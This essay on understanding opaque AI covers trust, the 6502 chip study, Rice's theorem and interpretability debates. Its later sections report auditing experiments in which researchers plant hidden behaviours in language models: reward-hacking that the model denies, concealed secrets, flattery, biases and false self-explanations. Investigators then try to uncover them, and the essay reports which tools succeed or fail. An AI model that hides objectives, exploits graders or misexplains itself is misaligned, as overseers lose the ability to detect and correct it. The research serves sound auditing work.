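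London's comparison with aspirin has a similar limit. Doctors can be confident in treatments of unknown mechanism because researchers have tested what happens when patients receive them. Developers of medical AI often test only whether a program's predictions match past records, and the pneumonia models passed that test even though they had learned a dangerous pattern about asthma. To justify the same confidence in such a program, researchers would have to compare patients whose doctors used it with similar patients whose doctors did not. Some of London's critics add that a program's benefit depends on how doctors interpret its answers, so a less accurate program that doctors understand better might help patients more.

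### Relying on things and trusting people

A patient who takes a pill relies on the pill, but she also trusts people. The philosopher Annette Baier argued in a 1986 essay that to trust someone is to depend on their goodwill, which gives them the power to betray you. Immanuel Kant's neighbours could rely on his punctual daily walk to set their clocks. If he had overslept one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he had never undertaken to keep time for them.

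A car cannot betray its owner in this sense. Volkswagen's customers relied on their cars to run cleanly and trusted the company not to deceive them, and the company betrayed them. Durán calls whatever distinguishes trust from mere reliance the "extra factor" and describes a continuing debate over whether people can trust AI systems or only rely on them. If Baier is right that trust depends on goodwill, people can trust a program's developers and testers, but they can trust the program itself only if it is capable of goodwill, which a record of correct answers would not show.

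People have to trust others because nobody can check everything they depend on. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the work alone. He argued that if anyone knew the result, either each author knew it without having all the evidence, or only the group knew it. Similarly, someone outside the group can have good reasons to believe that the experts have good reasons, even if she would not understand theirs. In 1991 Hardwig added that she depends on their honesty as well as their competence, since a careful fraud can be hard to detect.

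Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that accounts like this do not yet adequately handle opaque AI. In Hardwig's physics group, somebody could explain and defend each part of the work. If an essentially opaque program does one part, nobody in the group can defend every step of that part. Computational reliabilism offers a partial answer, because somebody can still defend the tests the program passed and explain why they were suitable. Whether this is enough depends on how closely the tests match the program's use, and on whether the testers would have reported a bad result.

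The people who need this knowledge are therefore often not the users. A gunner could fire proximity fuses without understanding radio because engineers and testers did, and aspirin worked for patients when nobody understood it. But in both cases somebody had checked the results against independent evidence, and the users had some reason to believe that the people who checked were competent and honest.

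Before the arrhythmia trial, a patient could rely on a doctor, the doctor on heart specialists, and the specialists on monitors that recorded fewer extra beats. All of these people may have been competent and honest, but none had evidence from a large randomised trial comparing death rates with and without the drugs.

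## Does looking inside give understanding?

Looking inside a system does not by itself give understanding, because someone can have a complete record of its internals and still be unable to say how they produce its behaviour. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by studying a 1970s computer chip with the methods neuroscientists use on brains, then comparing the results with what engineers already knew about the chip.

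### A chip with no secrets

The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. The Atari game console used an almost identical version. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in registers, which are small stores on the chip. The circuit that adds is made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether any of the methods would lead to a description like this one.

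Enthusiasts had already dissolved the casing of several copies of the chip in hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors were connected. They used this wiring diagram to build a simulation accurate enough to run video games. Jonas and Kording ran ten seconds each of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, with nobody playing. They could read the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do for a brain.

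Neuroscientists often study what a part of the brain does by observing what an animal can no longer do when that part is disabled. Jonas and Kording similarly disabled one transistor at a time, by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Effect of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game failed | 1,565 |
| One game failed | 186 |
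| Two games failed | 200 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

No part of the chip is specialised for a particular game, though a researcher who knew nothing about chips might conclude that some of the 186 were "Donkey Kong transistors". Suppose a transistor matters only when an addition carries a one into the last column, and of the games tested, only *Donkey Kong* does such a sum before showing its first picture. Disabling the transistor would stop only *Donkey Kong* in the test, but any other game that needed such a sum would fail too. The 1,565 transistors that seemed to do nothing are just as hard to interpret. Some may belong to circuits that the games had not yet used, and others may have been on anyway.

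### Patterns that meant little

Another common method is to measure how a nerve cell's activity varies with what an animal sees. Jonas and Kording found a few transistors whose activity varied strongly with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. None of the five they displayed was directly involved in setting the brightness. Their activity probably varied because the games went through different stages, some with brighter pictures than others.

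Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms much like those in brain recordings. Some researchers treat such rhythms in brains as clues to how regions communicate, but the chip's rhythms were a by-product of its calculations and revealed little about where information went.

The methods also got some things right. Jonas and Kording tested whether past activity in one region helped predict later activity in another. The test correctly suggested that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that collects results. But in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers.

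They also summarised the activity of all the transistors as six overall patterns. One closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. They could identify these patterns because they already knew the purposes of 25 signals. Knowing that the chip has a clock still does not explain how it adds numbers.

### Is a chip enough like a brain?

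Methods that fail on a chip may still work on a brain. Neurons are noisy, have far more inputs than transistors and can take over some of the work of damaged neighbours. Brain regions may also be more specialised than transistors, which would make it more informative to measure what each region responds to.

Jonas and Kording accept these differences and warn against generalising from processors to brains. They reply that most of them should make the chip easier to study, since it is small, has no noise and has only one physical type of transistor. This is a good answer about noise and size, but not about specialisation. If brain regions are specialised, removing one could be informative even though removing a transistor was not. The experiment shows that these methods can produce convincing but misleading results, but it doesn't show how often they do so in neuroscience.

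One could also object that the games were a poor choice of input. Starting a game uses many circuits at once, while an engineer investigating an unfamiliar chip would try one simple instruction at a time. Jonas and Kording largely agree. They write that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single calculation, and that someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. They had access to the inside, but they also needed control over the inputs and a hypothesis about what to look for, which an outside investigator needs too.

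### What nobody can read from a program

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no general procedure can answer every question about a program's behaviour from its code. This limit exists even though programs might seem easier to understand than transistors, because people write them in languages that other people can read.

No checker can correctly predict, for every program it reads, whether the program will ever open a certain valve. Given any program P that has nothing to do with the valve, we can write a program Q that runs P and then opens the valve. Q opens the valve if and only if P finishes, so if such a checker existed, we could use it to find out whether P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of a program's input-output behaviour, except those that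 all programs have or none do.

Despite the theorem, programmers can still prove that a particular program is safe, and they can make this easier by writing it simply. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, while the Atari console had 128 bytes (1,024 bits) of working memory. A checker with a complete description of the console could in principle follow its states until one repeated. In practice this might take impossibly long, because 1,024 bits allow about 10³⁰⁸ patterns.

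The theorem also does not apply to a neural network that always finishes after a fixed number of steps. But the network has far too many possible inputs to check them all, and people usually cannot tell from its weights how it will respond to the unchecked ones.

### Three things to see

People who ask for a more transparent system may want different kinds of information. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2022), distinguishes knowledge of the algorithm, of how programmers wrote it in code, and of how the code runs on particular hardware and data. She argues that researchers should look for whichever kind is most useful for their task.

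In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely reported that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong. A scientist whose results this error affected could have checked the algorithm and every line of code without finding a mistake, because the fault was in the chip.

Jonas and Kording had the opposite problem. They had a complete record of each run and were looking for the algorithm. Developers of large neural networks are in a similar position. They know the code that multiplies the weights and can record every number it produces, but usually cannot describe the procedure the trained weights carry out. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford criticise the common assumption that seeing a system lets people know how it works and govern it.

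### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that important decisions should rest on models that people can understand directly instead of black boxes. One of her examples is a model that uses three rules to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. On records from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program whose formula is secret.

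Rudin objects to explaining a black box after it has been built. A common method is to train a simple model to imitate the black box, then use the simple model to explain the black box's decisions. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, but one that agrees with it on 900 of 1,000 loan applications gives a misleading account of the other 100.

An explanation can match a model's decisions and still be wrong about how the model makes them. Suppose a bank's model judges applicants by postcode, and people in some postcodes earn more. An imitation of the model that uses only income could make nearly the same decisions and lead the bank to think postcode played no part.

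Rudin's argument is strongest for tables of facts about people, where readable models are often about as accurate as unreadable ones, as with the pneumonia model that doctors could read as a set of graphs. It is weaker where nobody has found a readable model that works as well. A readable model also doesn't guarantee that its users will understand it. People who could see a formula for apartment prices were no better at noticing when it was badly wrong than people who couldn't see it.

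In 2020 the philosopher Maya Krishnan questioned whether interpretability should be a goal at all. She argued that words such as "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, which makes them hard to use in solving the problems that led people to ask for interpretability. She thought it better to start with the problem itself. A bank worried that its model treats women unfairly, for instance, can compare the model's decisions on similar applications from women and men, which requires only inputs and outputs.

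Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, takes a similarly practical view of medicine. He argues that a model's opacity is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that the model works for new patients, or harder for doctors to make good decisions with it.

Krishnan is right that a demand for interpretability can be too vague to satisfy. But starting with the problem works only if someone knows what it is. The bank could compare men and women because it was already worried about sex discrimination, whereas Caruana and his colleagues found the chest-pain pattern in their pneumonia model only by reading its graphs.

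### Understanding the model or the world

Scientists often use models to understand something else, such as a disease or a chemical reaction. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that a model's complexity need not prevent this understanding. She argues that the limit comes from link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to be about. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), she describes this evidence as external, meaning scientists have to look for it outside the model.

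She compares two neural networks that classify images. One identifies skin cancer from photographs, and doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous. The other supposedly infers people's sexual orientation from their faces. Even if its answers match the labels in its data, nobody has shown that sexual orientation is related to facial features themselves, and the network may be responding to make-up, glasses or the way people photograph themselves. The two networks may be equally hard to interpret, but researchers can learn much more from the skin cancer network.

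Jensen (2026) reports in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* that Sullivan compares such networks to the toy models that scientists use to explore ideas. Until researchers have reduced the link uncertainty, a network can show only how something might happen. A toy model of a town, for example, can show that neighbourhoods may become segregated even if each family would accept a mixed one, but it can't show that this happened in Chicago.

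Critics reply that Sullivan is right only about a weak kind of understanding. Evidence that moles and cancer are related may justify using the network, but explaining why a particular mole is dangerous requires knowing which of its features matter, and the network may have found features that no doctor knows about. Sullivan can partly accept this, since she thinks scientists need some knowledge of the general features a model relies on, though not of every detail of how it works.

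The pneumonia model supports both sides. Its graphs exposed the asthma pattern, but only knowledge of hospital practice could explain it.

### Auditors with and without access

These arguments don't settle how much it helps in practice to see inside a system. Since 2025, AI researchers have tested this by training language models to have a hidden property and asking investigators to find it. The researchers know what the property is, so they can check the investigators' findings against the right answer, as with the 6502.

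Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describe an early test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in the programs that grade AI answers, and to deny doing so. Four teams of researchers then tried to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed.

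This is some evidence that inside access helps, but it comes from one model and four teams. It also does not separate the effect of examining the network from the effect of reading its training data, which included documents about the behaviour the researchers wanted to instil.

Later studies used more models and replaced the human teams with AI systems. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to act on a secret but deny knowing it. One gave hints about a secret word, one followed coded instructions, and one answered as though it knew whether the user was male or female.

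The most effective outside method was to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Having the model write the user's next message also worked well. With these methods, an auditor found the coded instructions and the user's sex more than 90 per cent of the time. None of the methods worked well for the secret word when the auditor asked about it directly.

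The methods that looked inside the model helped less. One was the logit lens, which converts activity in the middle of the network into the words the network would produce if processing stopped there. Another was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the activity into features that people can label. Both usually improved the auditor's guesses, but a related method sometimes produced words associated with both sexes, which could mislead the auditor. Often there was also nothing to find, because a model can refuse to answer without using the secret.

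### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

For a larger comparison in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, in four versions of a model. An AI investigator examined each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

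With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool, which gave the model pieces of text to continue without the usual conversation format, raised this to 58 per cent. The next two tools, which also worked from outside the model, reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent.

Tools for looking inside the models helped or hurt depending on how the researchers had trained the models. When the models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and the training not to admit it was relatively mild, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. When the training not to admit it was stricter, the tools lowered the rate by 3 or 4 percentage points.

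But a helper model gave the best outside tools an advantage by writing many varied prompts for them. Without the helper, the same methods did no better than ordinary conversation. Text completion may also have done well because many of the models had learned from documents, so they tended to continue a text with more of the same material. The experiment compares particular tools, so it is weaker evidence about inside and outside access in general.

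An inside tool helped a lot with some behaviours. In one group of models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which picked out features related to regulation. With the best outside tools, the investigator found it in 15 of 16. No inside tool helped to find models that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, but with an outside tool the investigator found them in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

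Some tools that work on a network's internals also produced false alarms. One added a pattern to the network's activity that was meant to make the network more honest. The altered models often reported faults they did not have. The investigator spent time on these instead of the real behaviour, and its success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

The headline figures do not measure false alarms, because investigators were not penalised for making nine wrong guesses out of ten. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the experiment could not show how often investigators would report one in a model that had none.

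### When a model's explanation is false

Outside methods work well when a model can describe its own behaviour accurately. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when it cannot, using 720 small models trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model followed a rule that used one to four of the facts. Some models were also trained to explain their rule correctly, and others to give a false explanation based on irrelevant facts. The rest were not trained to give an explanation.

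An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the other 90. Its average accuracy, in per cent, depended on what else it saw:

| Extra information | No explanation taught | True explanation taught | False explanation taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching (inside) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Circuit tracing (inside) | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

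Asking the models was the best method when they could explain themselves correctly. Otherwise, the best was relevance patching, which estimates how much each fact affected the decision and gave the auditor about four more correct predictions out of 90. Most of the other methods that look inside the model, including the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, were hardly better than no extra information.

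An auditor that read the false explanations also named the irrelevant facts 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 15.2 per cent expected by chance. Relevance patching did not significantly increase such false alarms.

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any inside tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I ÷ 2).

I is the information, in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), that the tool adds to what the auditor already knows about the model's next decision. A tool that adds 0.02 nats can improve accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If the auditor has already learned everything about the next decision by asking questions, I is zero and the tool cannot help.

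They then examined why most of the inside methods failed. The results of relevance patching depended mainly on whether a fact affected the decision, while those of the logit lens depended mainly on which fact it was. A car's colour may be easy to find in the network's activity even if it doesn't affect the model's decision, just as some of the 6502's transistors tracked the screen's brightness without controlling it.

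However, the auditor in this experiment could not choose its questions. If it could have, it might have changed one fact at a time and checked whether the decision changed, as in the test suggested for the asthma rule. That might have revealed much of what relevance patching found, without looking inside the system. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting auditors choose their questions in future experiments.

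### Planted flaws and natural ones

Interpretability researchers now doubt how much such experiments reveal about AI systems in ordinary use, because training a model intensively on one odd behaviour can leave unusually clear traces in its activity. Cywiński and colleagues noticed this problem in an earlier draft of their work, where their methods for looking inside the model did unrealistically well at finding the secret word. When they added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data, the advantage shrank.

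In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically. They trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

For most of these models, an investigator who read ordinary replies on unrelated subjects learned almost nothing about the quirk, but inside methods could find it in some models. Their success varied greatly with the training method. They often did worse when the researchers had mixed the quirk into the model's normal training, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise. They did much worse still on models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that current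 tests of this kind may be a poor guide to how well inside methods work.

Whether looking inside helps also depends on the type of flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports an experiment on medical models with planted biases. Three methods that use the models' internals all helped an auditor find biases about race, but one of them, steering, made the auditor less likely to find biases about age.

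Researchers still see value in methods that look inside a model. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that these methods can complement questioning for some models, but that developers should test any tool on models trained in many different ways. Zhong and colleagues want new methods that identify which parts of a network's activity affect its decisions, rather than what information the activity contains. Before a model is released, outside auditors can usually only question it, as Cywiński and colleagues point out, so even good tools of this kind would at first be useful mainly to developers.

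*Would this change your answer?* (2026) acknowledges that it is unclear whether improvements measured on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. Nobody has a list of right answers to check results against for natural flaws, so the study tests explanations by experiment. If an explanation implies that a model refused a request because of one sentence, a researcher can remove the sentence, ask again and see whether the model still refuses.
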